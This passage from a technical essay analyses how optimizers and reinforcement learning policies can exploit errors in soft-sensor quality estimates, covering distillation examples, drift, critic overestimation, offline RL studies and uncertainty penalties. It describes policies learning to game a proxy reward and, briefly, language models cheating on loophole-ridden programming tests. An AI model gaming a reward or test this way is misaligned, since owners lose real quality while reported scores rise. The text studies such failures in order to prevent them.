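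But the team then has to decide how to run the plant while it collects the new data. Kresta, Marlin and MacGregor (1994) studied this with two distillation cases in *Development of inferential process models using PLS*. They concluded that data from a plant without feedback control usually cannot be used to build an estimator for a control loop, and that the team should collect data under feedback as similar as possible to the final scheme. This is hard to do because the final scheme needs the estimator that the team is trying to build.

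Ghadrdan and colleagues explain why an estimator that is best for monitoring can be bad for control. Suppose a reading equals the true quality plus noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. The best estimate for monitoring is half the reading, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler shrink uncertain estimates. If a controller uses this estimate to raise quality by one unit, it adjusts the plant until the estimate has risen by one. This requires the reading to rise by two, so the true quality rises by about two units. For control, the estimate in this example should be the full reading, however large the noise.

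They then compared training conditions on a linear model of a distillation column, estimating both product compositions from eight temperatures. Each estimator learned from 32 simulated data points. For partial least squares, the median errors over 150 runs were:

| How the column ran during training | Error when monitoring the same kind of operation | Error when the estimate controls the column |
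|---|---|---|
| Flows varied freely | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| A controller held the true compositions at their targets | 0.014 | 0.192 |
| A controller held one temperature and one flow at their targets | 0.016 | 0.055 |

The estimator with the lowest monitoring error had by far the highest error in control, so a team that chose between these estimators by held-out error would pick the worst one for that use.

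However, it remains unclear which training condition is dangerous. In a parallel comparison, Ghadrdan and colleagues calculated estimators directly from the known column model, and the order was reversed. In control, the estimator designed for freely varying flows had an error of 0.197, compared with 0.022 for the one designed for controlled compositions. This agrees with Kresta and colleagues but conflicts with the table above, and Ghadrdan and colleagues don't explain why. Both comparisons show that errors can grow about tenfold when an estimator moves from monitoring to control.

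### A pilot column controlled by its own estimates

The clearest physical experiment is an older one, reported in Mejdell and Skogestad's *Composition Estimator in a Pilot-Plant Distillation Column Using Multiple Temperatures* (1991). They used an 11-tray column that separated ethanol from butanol, and built three estimators from 17 steady-state runs of the real column and two from 32 simulated runs. All five estimators used partial least squares on the column's temperatures.

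In the first test, ordinary temperature controllers ran the column through large changes, and a gas chromatograph analysed liquid samples, usually every two minutes. The best estimator built from real runs followed both products closely. The simulation-based estimators, after a bias update at the start, were less accurate but still reasonably good.

For the second test, Mejdell and Skogestad used one of the simulation-based estimators for feedback control. Two controllers adjusted reflux (the condensed liquid returned to the top of the column) and heating to keep the estimated compositions at their set points, while the experimenters changed the set points and disturbed the feed. The estimates followed the set points very well, so the result would have looked excellent on the control system's own display. But the chromatograph showed that the true bottom composition deviated substantially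 once the column moved to the new operating point.

The controllers forced the estimate to its target, so the estimator's error became an error in product quality, even though no optimizer was searching for favourable errors. The experiment therefore shows that a well-controlled estimate is no evidence of well-controlled quality.

Mejdell and Skogestad traced most of the difference between the simulation-based estimator and the best real-data estimator to the weight on one temperature, at the tray where the feed enters. Adjusting that weight gave excellent estimates in both tests. They suspected that the simulation modeled the feed incorrectly, because it assumed liquid at its boiling point, whereas a heater on the real column held the feed at 91 °C. The best estimator from real runs also performed better in the second test, without any bias update. But it only processed the recorded temperatures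 and never controlled the column, so the experiment does not show how it would have performed if used for control.

### Transients and drift

Most industrial soft sensors are static, meaning they estimate from the present readings as if the plant had settled. During a change, some readings respond before others. *Dynamic compensation of static estimators from Loss method* (2013) deals with estimators that combine fast and slow measurements and can therefore first move in the wrong direction after a change.

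The pressure-compensated estimator from the distillation example can have a related fault. Suppose the pressure gauge responds immediately and the tray temperature follows about five minutes later. If the optimizer lowers the pressure by 0.1 bar per minute, the tray stays about 1.5 °C warmer than it would be at equilibrium. The formula gives a lower impurity for a warmer tray, so it estimates 1.7% when the true impurity is 2.0%. This error lasts until the pressure reaches its lower limit. Raising the pressure at the same rate causes an equal error in the other direction, so the fault improves the optimizer's score only if the score includes the period of falling pressure but not the period of rising pressure.

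Estimators that use only temperatures are less affected by this. On the pilot column, the estimates changed slightly earlier than the analysed samples, mainly because liquid took time to reach the sampling valves. Mejdell and Skogestad also report that a static estimator of simulated compositions performed almost as well in feedback control as a Kalman filter, which models the plant's dynamics explicitly. They attribute this to temperatures and compositions responding at similar speeds. Adding flow measurements did not significantly improve the static estimates and made the dynamic ones worse.

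Over weeks and months, the relation between readings and quality can change even if the controller does not. A catalyst loses activity, deposits increase the pressure drop, or a new feedstock brings components absent from the training data. Extra components matter a great deal in distillation because they change the boiling temperature without necessarily changing the split between the two components of interest. When Mejdell and Skogestad added a lighter and a heavier component to their simulated mixture and varied both, the variance explained by three sums of untransformed temperatures fell from 94.2% to 56.8%. Using four sums of logarithmic temperatures raised it to 95.8%. The training states again included this variation, which would be missing from the records of a plant with a constant supplier.

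Funatsu compares three ways of keeping a soft sensor up to date. A time-difference model estimates the change in quality from the change in readings. A moving-window model refits to the latest records, and a just-in-time model fits to past records that resemble the present readings.

| What drifts | Time difference | Moving window | Just-in-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality shifts by a constant | Copes at any speed | Copes if the shift is gradual | Fails |
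| Readings shift by a constant | Copes at any speed | Copes if the shift is gradual | Copes at any speed |
| The slope between readings and quality changes | Fails | Copes if the change is gradual | Copes partly |

The last row matters most for an optimizer because the slope determines which direction looks like an improvement. None of the three methods fully handles an abrupt change in slope, and a bias update does not help.

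Good control can also weaken a moving-window model. If the controller keeps the plant steady for long enough, the window fills with nearly identical records whose differences are mostly noise, and the model loses what it learned from earlier, more varied operation. When the plant's operating conditions next change, the estimate can be badly wrong. Funatsu's remedy is to add a new record only if its quality value differs enough from those of stored records with similar readings, or if its readings are new. On data from a Mitsubishi Chemical distillation column, this improved predictions from a window of 50 records.

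Some soft sensors drift slowly. The real-data estimators on the pilot column needed no correction after about half a year. At Dow, according to Chemical Processing, sensors for the nitrogen oxide emissions of two gas turbines passed their accuracy audits for ten years, and engineers did not need to change the model structure even after both turbines were mechanically rebuilt. Dow used these sensors for monitoring, so their record is weak evidence of how they would perform with an optimizer rewarded for lowering the estimate.

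### How far small changes can move an estimate

Researchers often test neural networks with adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly in whatever combination moves the output furthest. The same idea can be used to measure a soft sensor's sensitivity. For a linear estimator, if each reading can change by at most δ, the largest possible change in the estimate is exactly δ times the sum of the absolute weights.

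Ghadrdan and colleagues give the weights of a partial least squares estimator for a column that separates four alcohols. The estimator uses eight temperatures, and one of its outputs is the fraction of 1-propanol in the top product, which has a set point of 0.0095. The absolute values of the weights for that output add up to about 0.039 per °C. If each temperature is off by 0.1 °C in the direction that adds to the error, the estimate therefore moves by 0.0039, or about 41% of the set point. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C would typically move it by only about 0.0016, so tests with random noise would understate the worst case by a factor of more than two.

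For a neural network, the local slopes replace the weights. These slopes vary between operating points, so an engineer has to repeat the calculation wherever the optimizer may take the plant. A search in many small steps can also find larger movements than the slope at the starting point indicates.

These figures are upper limits for an optimizer that acts through the plant. Its few manipulated variables move the eight temperatures together, so the worst combination may be physically impossible. Someone who falsifies the data before it reaches the soft sensor can change each temperature reading independently. A soft sensor can also make large errors even if it is insensitive to small changes in its inputs. In the distillation example, a tray temperature error of 0.1 °C moves the estimate by only 0.02 points, which most engineers would call robust, but an ordinary pressure change produces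 an error of 0.6 points.

### Estimators built on cause and physics

An estimator for control should predict how quality changes when the optimizer acts. Ghadrdan and colleagues express this as a condition on a linear estimator. Let G_x be the change in the readings per unit change in each manipulated variable, and G_y the resulting change in true quality. If H contains the estimator's weights, the condition is

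H G_x = G_y.

The left-hand side is the change in the estimate when the manipulated variables move, and the right-hand side is the change in quality. When the two are equal, Δe is zero, so the optimizer cannot exploit the soft sensor's error by moving these variables. Among all weights that satisfy this condition, the method chooses those with the smallest expected error from disturbances and measurement noise.

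In the distillation example, the condition gives the pressure correction. Raising the pressure by 1 bar raises the temperature by 3 °C and the pressure reading by 1 bar, but does not change the true impurity. With a temperature weight of −0.2 and a pressure weight of c, the condition is −0.2 × 3 + c = 0, so c is 0.6.

In the comparison based on the known column model, the estimator with this condition had an error of 0.0187 under all four ways of running the column. Estimators designed for monitoring had errors of 0.0156 to 0.0176 in the settings they were designed for, but up to 0.197 when used for control. The condition makes the estimator slightly less accurate on ordinary records, so a team that selects models by held-out error alone would tend to reject it.

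The condition requires accurate gains, G_x and G_y, for every manipulated variable, and these come from deliberate tests or a trusted model. When Ghadrdan and colleagues derived the gains from data recorded under tight composition control, the error in control was 0.067, compared with 0.192 for partial least squares on the same data. But partial least squares reached 0.018 when it was trained on data with freely varying flows. In these simulations, changing the data reduced the error more than changing the method did. The condition also assumes a linear plant, so in a strongly nonlinear process it would hold only near the operating point where the gains were measured.

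Physical knowledge can supply relations that the records lack, as the boiling data did for the pressure correction. But the pilot column's simulation-based estimator contained far more physics than the one built from real runs and still gave wrong estimates of the bottom product, probably because of a single wrong assumption about the feed.

Mejdell and Skogestad therefore proposed combining simulation with data from real runs. Their method builds a first estimator from a simulation, which can cover feeds and products that are difficult to produce on the real column. A second estimator learns the difference between the first one's estimates and the laboratory values from real runs, and the method adds the two outputs. In directions that the real runs did not cover, this correction is constant, so the response to a change there comes entirely from the simulation.

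## How a reinforcement learning policy learns to raise the estimate

A set-point optimizer compares operating points and recommends one, whereas a reinforcement learning policy chooses a new move every few minutes and is trained on scores for whole sequences of moves. If a soft sensor supplies those scores, training can produce a policy that takes the plant to conditions where the sensor's errors raise the score and keeps it there.

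The reward for each step is typically the estimated quality minus the operating cost. In the distillation column example, the estimator without a pressure correction is ŷ = 2.0 − 0.2ΔT. Suppose the team rewards each percentage point by which the estimated impurity falls below 2.0%, gives no further reward below the specification limit of 1.4%, and deducts 0.1 for each extra tonne of steam per hour. Warming the tray by 3 °C takes either two extra tonnes of steam per hour or 1 bar of extra pressure.

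| Operation | Estimated impurity | True impurity | Reward per step | Reward if based on true impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Extra steam | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Extra pressure | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.6 | 0 |

### The training loop

At the start of training, the policy's moves are nearly random. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) describes a common design in which a neural network outputs a mean and a spread for the next move, and the software draws the move from that distribution. Because of the spread, the policy also tries moves other than the one that currently looks best. On the column, some of these moves add steam and others raise the pressure, and the soft sensor scores the outcome of each.

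The reward for a single step is a poor guide to the move just made, because the tray warms up only some minutes later. Many methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the total future reward after a given move in a given state. Each step into the future reduces a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. The critic learns to match

target = r + γ × (critic's value one step later).

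High values spread backwards through this formula. With γ = 0.97, staying at the higher pressure earns a reward of 0.6 per step, which adds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.97), or 20. Once the critic has learned this value, it assigns 0.97 × 20, or 19.4, to a move that leads there one step later, and 18.8 to the move before that, even if neither move earns any reward itself. Staying at the higher steam flow is worth only 0.4/0.03, or 13.3.

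The procedure then makes the policy more likely to choose moves with high critic values. The policy raises the pressure more often, so a growing share of the training data comes from high-pressure operation, and the critic's predictions there become more accurate. In the end the policy raises the pressure whenever it is low. The owner gets an apparent improvement of 20 but loses a real improvement worth 13.3. This loss does not show up in the critic's error, because the critic correctly predicts the sum of the soft sensor's scores.

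### Errors that add up over time

Independent random errors of 0.1 points typically add up to about 1 point over 100 steps, because most of them cancel, whereas a constant error of 0.1 points adds up to 10. Training on summed rewards therefore favours persistent errors, and a policy can make an error persist by keeping the plant in the conditions where it occurs.

A policy can also accept an early loss to reach a larger reward. In the example, staying at high pressure is worth 20 and extra steam is worth 13.3, so training would still favour high pressure even if reaching it meant first losing 5 to off-specification product. A search that accepts only immediate improvements would stop before such a loss.

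Some learned models use their own earlier predictions as inputs, so errors can build up in the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in System Identification* (Martin H., Fernández and colleagues, 2022) identifies this accumulation as a particularly important difficulty in learning models for long forecasts. Suppose a model computes the next quality value as 0.95 times the previous one plus the effect of the controls, and overstates that effect by 0.01 at a particular control setting. After one step the error is 0.01. If the policy keeps the controls at that setting and the model keeps using its own predictions, the error approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.95), or 0.2.

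The reward in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) comes from a model of roughly this kind. On a superconducting tape production line with readings every ten seconds, a ridge regression (a linear fit that keeps its weights small) predicts a quality variable, the critical current, which is the largest current the tape can carry without resistance. The policy adjusts the current and voltage of a heater. The regression explains 99.64% of the variation, and the paper describes it as a reliable reward signal.

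That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regression's dominant inputs include recent readings of the critical current itself. If readings ten seconds apart had a correlation of 0.998, repeating the last reading would explain about 99.6% of the variation without using any information about the heater. The policy needs an estimate of how the heater settings affect the critical current, and the heater current is only allowed to range from 23.14 to 23.19 amperes. This narrow range limits how far the policy can stray, but it also gives the regression little variation from which to learn the heater's effect.

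### Transients that look like good quality

Set-point optimizers usually compare steady states, whereas a policy can keep changing the plant's operating conditions. The pressure-compensated estimator from the previous section, with its five-minute temperature lag, reads 0.3 points too low while the pressure falls by 0.1 bar per minute and too high while it rises. The two errors cancel over a full pressure cycle, so a policy scored by the average estimate gains nothing from cycling the pressure.

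A pass-or-fail score changes this. Suppose the policy receives a reward for every minute in which the estimated impurity is at most 1.8%, while the true impurity stays at 2.0%. Steady operation receives no reward. If the policy lets the pressure fall for 20 minutes, raises it by 2 bar almost at once and repeats the cycle, the estimate passes for about 7.5 of every 20 minutes. The quick rise produces a larger error in the other direction, but the reward doesn't depend on how far the estimate is above the limit.

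The length of a training run matters too. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on a simulated reactor and emphasizes operation near the steady state by multiplying the reward by a weight that grows during each run. With the published setting, the first half of a run carries about 6% of the total weight and the last tenth about 41%. If the reward were an estimate, this weighting would remove most of the benefit of a misread transient at the start of a run but increase the benefit of one at the end. The pressure could fall in the last minutes, and the run would end before the pressure had to rise. The paper avoids this problem by scoring the policy on the concentration that the simulation calculates.

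### What the critic adds

The critic also makes errors, and the winner's curse applies to them. To fill in the value one step later, the software uses a move that the policy chose because the critic gives it a high value. Suppose this selection adds an average overestimate of 0.1 at each step. The next target includes both this overestimate and those already present, so the total overestimate B satisfies B = γ(B + 0.1). With γ = 0.97, B is about 3.2, or 32 times the overestimate from a single step.

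A common remedy, clipped double-Q, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the reward but not for predicted safety violations, where the lower value could hide a danger. If the two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower value is on average 0.56 below the truth, which offsets some of the selection effect. However, both critics learn from the same soft sensor, so in the distillation example both assign 20 to the high-pressure state, and taking the lower value leaves the estimate at 20.

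The two kinds of error also differ in whether experience corrects them. If the critic overrates an untried move and the policy makes it on the plant, the next rewards are lower than predicted and the critic's value for that move falls. Estimator error stays in the rewards no matter how often the policy repeats a move.

### Live plant, learned simulator or records

Training on the live plant therefore corrects the critic, but it is expensive. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that trial-and-error learning can take tens of thousands of runs, which may cost too much on a physical system. It recommends virtual training only if the virtual environment closely resembles the real one.

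Laboratory values can correct the reward during live training, but only for the few steps at which someone draws a sample. The software has to store each sampled step and correct its reward when the result arrives.

A bias update based on the laboratory result can make the exploitation worse. Suppose the policy has raised the pressure by 1 bar, the estimate is 1.4% and the laboratory reports 2.0%. The control system adds 0.6 points to every estimate, and the reward falls to zero. Raising the pressure by another 1 bar brings the estimate back to 1.4%, while returning to normal pressure would raise it to 2.6%. The policy therefore gains reward by raising the pressure after each laboratory result until the pressure reaches a limit.

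Refitting the soft sensor makes better use of the same sample if pressure is one of its inputs. In the earlier regression, 1,100 records with almost constant pressure gave the pressure coefficient a standard error of 0.3. Adding one laboratory value at 1 bar above normal reduces that error to about 0.1, because the new record contains more pressure variation than all the others together.

Batch plants have the easier option of replacing the estimate in the reward with a laboratory measurement. Bloor and colleagues describe the usual aim in batch control as a result at the end of the batch, such as final quality or yield. A laboratory can measure this result for every batch, but the policy would then receive only one quality score per batch, which makes learning slow.

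The policy can easily make millions of moves in a learned simulator, but nobody can take a laboratory sample from a simulated column. The team uses laboratory values to fit the simulator and the soft sensor, and again when it retrains after the policy has run on the plant. Between the initial fit and the retraining, the policy can learn to exploit errors in both models. If the simulator is instead built from physical equations, it calculates the composition, and the team can base the reward on that value rather than the soft sensor's estimate, so that only the simulator's errors affect the reward.

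Offline reinforcement learning uses only records of past operation. These records contain some laboratory values, which can replace the estimates at the sampled steps. If the log stores a computed reward for each step, as *HOFLON*'s does, the team has to recompute those rewards before training. The records contain no laboratory values for moves that operators never made, and they cannot correct the critic's overestimates for those moves either. Kubosawa and colleagues describe offline training as reconnecting fragments of recorded operation, which cannot teach operations missing from the record. In their simulated column, a policy trained offline was worse at reaching purity targets than one trained by acting in the simulator.

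### Offline training on the Industrial Benchmark

In *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020) tested offline methods on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with delayed rewards and complex noise that resembles the control of a gas or wind turbine. They recorded 100,000 steps from each of three controllers (bad, mediocre and optimized), with between 0% and 100% of the actions replaced by random ones. This gave 16 different data sets, since the choice of controller makes no difference when every action is random.

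For the mediocre controller, the table gives the true score that 90% of the trained policies exceeded. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Share of random moves in the records | DDPG | BCQ | MOOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −960 | −103 | −83 |
| 40% | −960 | −73 | −75 |
| 80% | −960 | −107 | −69 |
| 100% | −178 | −69 | −64 |

DDPG is an ordinary critic-based method without protection against unrecorded moves. BCQ also uses a critic but stays close to recorded moves. MOOSE, the paper's own method, scores policies in four learned models of the process instead of using a critic, and it penalizes states and moves unlike those in the records. It had the best score on 14 of the 16 data sets.

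DDPG may have failed because its critic overrates moves missing from the records. Its score improved greatly when every move was random, which fits this explanation, but it did not improve when 80% were random, so missing data may not be the whole explanation. The paper reports true scores but not the critic's predictions, so the size of any overestimate is unknown.

Swazinna and colleagues also warn that a policy may exploit wrong reward estimates from a learned model and look excellent in simulation but perform very poorly on the real system. This risk motivates MOOSE, but they do not measure it by comparing simulated with real scores. The benchmark records exact rewards and contains no soft sensor, so the study concerns errors in the critic and the learned process model.

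They also stress that offline reinforcement learning has no reliable equivalent of the held-out test for choosing among trained policies, and this difficulty applies equally to soft sensors. A team that trains ten policies and keeps the one with the highest estimated return repeats the selection that causes the winner's curse.

### Combustion control at four power plants

DeepThermal recommends settings for coal-fired boilers and has run in four Chinese power plants. Zhan and colleagues trained it on one to two years of records, usually one to two million time steps per plant. A recurrent neural network learned to predict the next readings, the reward and violations of safety limits. The reward is 0.8 times combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times the reduction in nitrogen oxides. During training, the method discards simulated steps where the network's prediction is very sensitive to its inputs,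 and reduces the reward for operating conditions with few records.

Zhan and colleagues tested the system in trials of about one to two hours, in which operators adjusted the boiler as it recommended. At one power station, the largest efficiency gains at three loads were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points. At another, the largest gains were 0.56, 0.65 and 0.51 points. In one of these trials, nitrogen oxides fell from 128 to 119 mg/Nm³ and the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C. In another, the carbon left in the fly ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

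The gains are probably partly real, because less unburned carbon and cooler exhaust gas both indicate better combustion. Their size is less certain, because the trials had no parallel control period and the reported figures are maximum increases over the initial value. If the efficiency reading fluctuated randomly by 0.1 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would average 0.23 points above the mean without any improvement. Successive readings in a boiler are not independent, so this effect would be smaller.

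The paper does not explain how the plants determined efficiency. Engineers often calculate it from heat losses, including exhaust heat and unburned carbon. If the plants did this, readings of those two losses would not independently confirm the efficiency figure. The reward may therefore have contained an estimate of efficiency, but the paper's safeguards address errors in the learned simulator. It reports no exploitation of errors in either the simulator or the efficiency estimate.

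Its additional tests on simulated robots show what can happen without safeguards. MBPO, which trains a policy in a learned model with no penalty for leaving the data, scored 140 on a hopping robot, while the recorded runs averaged 1,022 and the DeepThermal method scored 1,264. The variety of the records also matters. With more varied records of the same robot, MBPO scored 1,601 against a recorded average of 471. It fell below the recorded average on two of six data sets, so a learned model does not always mislead a policy.

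### A methanol column and its simulator

Kubosawa and colleagues worked with a methanol distillation plant that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train operators. Their guidance system uses three learned policies. The first adjusts a physical simulator until it reproduces the plant's readings, the second uses the simulator to plan the moves that bring the product to a target purity, and the third corrects the plan when the plant departs from the forecast. In an earlier trial on the plant, the system changed the purity as planned, even though the experimenters sprayed the column with water to imitate heavy rain.

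The planning policy therefore optimizes for the purity that the simulator calculates. If the simulator related temperature to purity incorrectly, the third policy might not detect the error, because the temperatures could match the forecast even when the purity did not.

The 2022 study tests the first policy as a soft sensor. Its reward rises as the mismatch between simulated and measured temperatures and flows falls, so it does not reward quality. After training on 50 simulated and 25 real days, the policy had root mean squared errors on one further real day of about 1.5 percentage points for feed purity and 0.14 for top product purity. An ordinary neural network trained on 200 simulated days had errors of about 17 and 5 points, respectively.

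Even this reward can be high when the estimates are wrong. Kubosawa and colleagues note that an offset in the steam meter and a change in heat loss can have the same effect on the column's heat balance, so a policy free to adjust both could match the readings with false values. They also let the software reduce the weight of sensors that the simulator reproduces poorly. Temperatures in the middle of the column are the hardest to reproduce because they depend on composition, so the software can raise the reward by giving less weight to the readings most informative about purity. The laboratory samples suggest that neither problem was serious on the test day, but one day of samples is little evidence.

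In *SMPL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built simulators of five processes, including penicillin production and beer fermentation, and report that reinforcement learning algorithms tended to exploit them. The simulators consist of equations, many of them approximations that become distorted outside their range, so the fault is again in the process model. They also set the penalty for a failed run at least as high as the total loss from receiving the worst possible reward at every step. With a smaller penalty, a policy that was losing reward at each step could have gained by breaking the simulation early.

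### Evidence on estimated quality as a reward

Of the process studies described here, only the one on superconducting tape clearly uses a learned estimate of product quality as its reward. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a review, lists another, a 2021 study by Knaak and colleagues on a form of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal powder layer by layer. One network estimates surface roughness from camera images, a random forest predicts how quality changes from layer to layer, and a policy sets the laser's power and speed to improve the predicted quality. The review warns that rewards learned from data make such policies vulnerable under unseen conditions.

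Developers often train language models on the scores of a learned reward model, which is partly comparable to training a policy on a soft sensor's estimate. If the scores keep rising while the quality that people care about falls, researchers call it overoptimization. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded correct and cheating answers separately in 325 training runs on programming tasks. The reward came from tests with known loopholes, not a learned model, so the study is closer to a faulty inspection procedure than to a soft sensor. Models that cheated more often before training did not necessarily get to cheating in half their answers sooner. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task all changed the timing. If this carries over to process control, a policy that rarely exploits the estimator early in training could still come to do so most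 of the time.

A brief search of research preprints found no documented plant in which a controller raised a soft sensor's reading without raising quality. The search did not cover trade journals, news or company reports, so such cases may well exist. They would also be easy to miss, because an engineer who finds a gap between the estimate and the laboratory value can attribute it to ordinary drift and apply a bias update. Companies also have little reason to publish such episodes. The closest physical evidence is Mejdell and Skogestad's pilot column, where ordinary feedback controllers held the estimated composition at its target while the true composition deviated.

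## Penalizing uncertain estimates

An optimizer finds favourable errors most easily in operating conditions where the soft sensor has few laboratory values to learn from. Some estimators report how uncertain each estimate is, and a team can use that figure to make such conditions less attractive. The optimizer then maximizes

ŷ − λσ

instead of ŷ. Here σ is the estimator's stated uncertainty, given as the standard deviation of its error, and λ is a positive number that the team chooses. The deduction λσ is the uncertainty penalty. With λ = 2, an estimated yield of 80% with a σ of 0.5 points scores 79, while an estimate of 82% with a σ of 2 points scores only 78. For a quality variable that should be low, such as impurity, the optimizer minimizes ŷ + λσ.

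### Where σ comes from

A Gaussian process calculates σ from the distance between a new operating point and the recorded ones. The model starts with the same variance v everywhere, and each record reduces the variance at points near it. If k lists the assumed covariances between the new point and the records, K contains the covariances among the records, and τ² is the variance of the laboratory error, then

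σ² = v − kᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k.

With a single exact record at distance d and the most common similarity measure, this reduces to σ² = v(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. If v is 1 and ℓ is 10 °C, σ is 0.47 at a distance of 5 °C, 0.80 at 10 °C and 0.99 at 20 °C. If the fitted length scale were 40 °C instead, σ at 20 °C would be only 0.47. The laboratory results affect σ only through the fitted values of v, ℓ and τ, so a result that contradicts the estimate does not by itself raise σ nearby.

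Neural networks have no such simple formula. The usual substitute is an ensemble, which consists of several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. With N networks, σ is the standard deviation of their estimates:

σ² = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²,

where f̄ is their average. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, point out a weakness of ensembles made of ReLU networks. Each network continues in a straight line beyond the data, so the ensemble signals unfamiliar conditions only if those lines happen to diverge.

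In the reactor example, the yield peaks at 70 °C but the records end at 60 °C. Suppose five ReLU networks all estimate 78% at 60 °C, and 94, 90, 97, 85 and 99% at 100 °C. The average at 100 °C is 93% and σ is 5 points, but the true yield is 62%. The error is six times σ because all five networks learned from the same rising part of the curve.

The average estimate and σ both grow in proportion to the distance from 60 °C, which gives the penalized score

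78 + (0.375 − 0.125λ)(T − 60).

If λ is below 3, the score keeps rising and the optimizer goes to the upper limit of 100 °C. If λ is above 3, the optimizer stays at 60 °C. No λ leads it to the true optimum at 70 °C.

### How large λ has to be

The earlier two-region example shows what λ must do even if σ is exactly right. It had 100 operating points with equal true values, half in a well-sampled region (σ = 0.2) and half in a poorly sampled one (σ = 1).

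| λ | Average best score, well-sampled | Average best score, poorly sampled | How often the poorly sampled region wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 2.25 | almost always |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | about 64% |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0 | about 46% |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.75 | about 11% |

A λ of 2 still favors the poorly sampled region on average, even though a single normal error exceeds two standard deviations upwards only 2.3% of the time. The highest of 50 independent normal errors averages 2.25σ, so the best penalized score in each region averages σ(2.25 − λ). If λ is below 2.25, the region with the larger σ has the higher average, so λ must exceed 2.25 to favor the well-sampled region.

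The required λ grows with the number of candidates because a longer search finds larger errors. For independent normal errors:

| Candidates | Largest error on average, in multiples of σ | λ that exceeds every error with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.41 |

The growth is slow, and a fine grid has fewer independent candidates than points. Still, a λ that worked for a search over two manipulated variables may be too small once the team adds three more. The poorly sampled region is also usually larger. If it contained 1,000 independent candidates and the well-sampled region still had 50, λ would have to exceed about 3.5.

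A large λ also blocks real improvements. With λ = 3.5, the current operating point scores −0.7 if its estimated gain is 0 and its σ is 0.2. An untried point with a σ of 1 then needs an estimated gain above 2.8 to beat it, so the optimizer rejects such a point even when its gain is correctly estimated at 2.

Smith and Winkler's shrinkage does not depend on the number of candidates, because it uses knowledge of how widely the true values vary. In the two-region example the true values are all equal, so every estimate shrinks to the same value and the poorly sampled region loses its advantage. A Gaussian process also shrinks its estimates, pulling those far from the data towards the mean. If its assumptions were exactly right, its estimate at the selected point would be correct on average, however many points the optimizer had compared. A penalty would then protect only against bad luck. In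 practice the assumptions are never exactly right, so the penalty also has to compensate for the resulting errors.

### Safety margins for a quality limit

Many plants only need to keep quality within a limit. Suppose the impurity may not exceed 1.4%, and the soft sensor's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. An optimizer that saves steam will hold the estimate ŷ at 1.4%, and the true impurity will exceed the limit about half the time. If the team instead requires ŷ + 0.33 to stay below 1.4, the estimate settles at 1.07% and violations fall to about 5%, because the margin of 0.33 is about 1.64 standard deviations and a normal error exceeds that in one direction 5% of the time. In the distillation example, this margin uses about 1.1 more tonnes of steam per hour.

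The 5% does not account for the optimizer selecting among many settings. Suppose it also considers 100 cheaper settings with independent errors, all with a true impurity of 1.5%. Each has only a 1.6% chance of passing with an estimate below 1.07%, but there is an 80% chance that at least one passes. If one does, an optimizer that looks for the cheapest acceptable setting will choose a setting that violates the limit.

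A team that does not want to assume a normal distribution can derive the margin from held-out laboratory values. In conformal prediction, for example, the software can sort the absolute errors on 100 held-out values and use the 96th smallest as the margin on either side of the estimate. The resulting interval has at least a 95% probability of containing the next laboratory value if the next operating point comes from the same population as the held-out ones. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) treats such intervals at its recommended process conditions as a conservative estimate with a safety margin. But the guarantee does not automatically cover recommended conditions, because they are not drawn at random from past operation.

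### Penalties on each step's reward

For a reinforcement learning policy, the penalty has to enter the reward at every step. *MOPO* (2020), short for Model-based Offline Policy Optimization, made this approach well known. It fits an ensemble of process models to past records, trains a policy in the learned models, and replaces the estimated reward r̂ with

r̃ = r̂ − λu,

where u is the uncertainty about the next state. The method builds on the penalty-free MBPO, which, according to *MOPO*, already did surprisingly well on recorded data compared with methods that learn no process model.

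In the distillation example, the estimated reward per step was 0.6 for extra pressure and 0.4 for extra steam. Suppose u is 0.1 at the raised pressure and zero with extra steam. With λ = 1, extra pressure still earns 0.5 per step, so training favours it. With λ = 3, it earns 0.3. At a discount factor of 0.97, staying at the raised pressure is then worth 10, compared with 13.3 for extra steam.

Deducting λσ at every step treats the errors as if they never cancelled. This is reasonable for a soft sensor whose error lasts as long as the plant stays in the same conditions, but excessive for measurement noise.

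MOPO's u estimates the error in the process model g, not in the soft sensor f. At the raised pressure, g might forecast the next temperature almost perfectly while f is wrong by 0.6 points. A team that uses a soft sensor for the reward therefore also needs to deduct the sensor's own σ.

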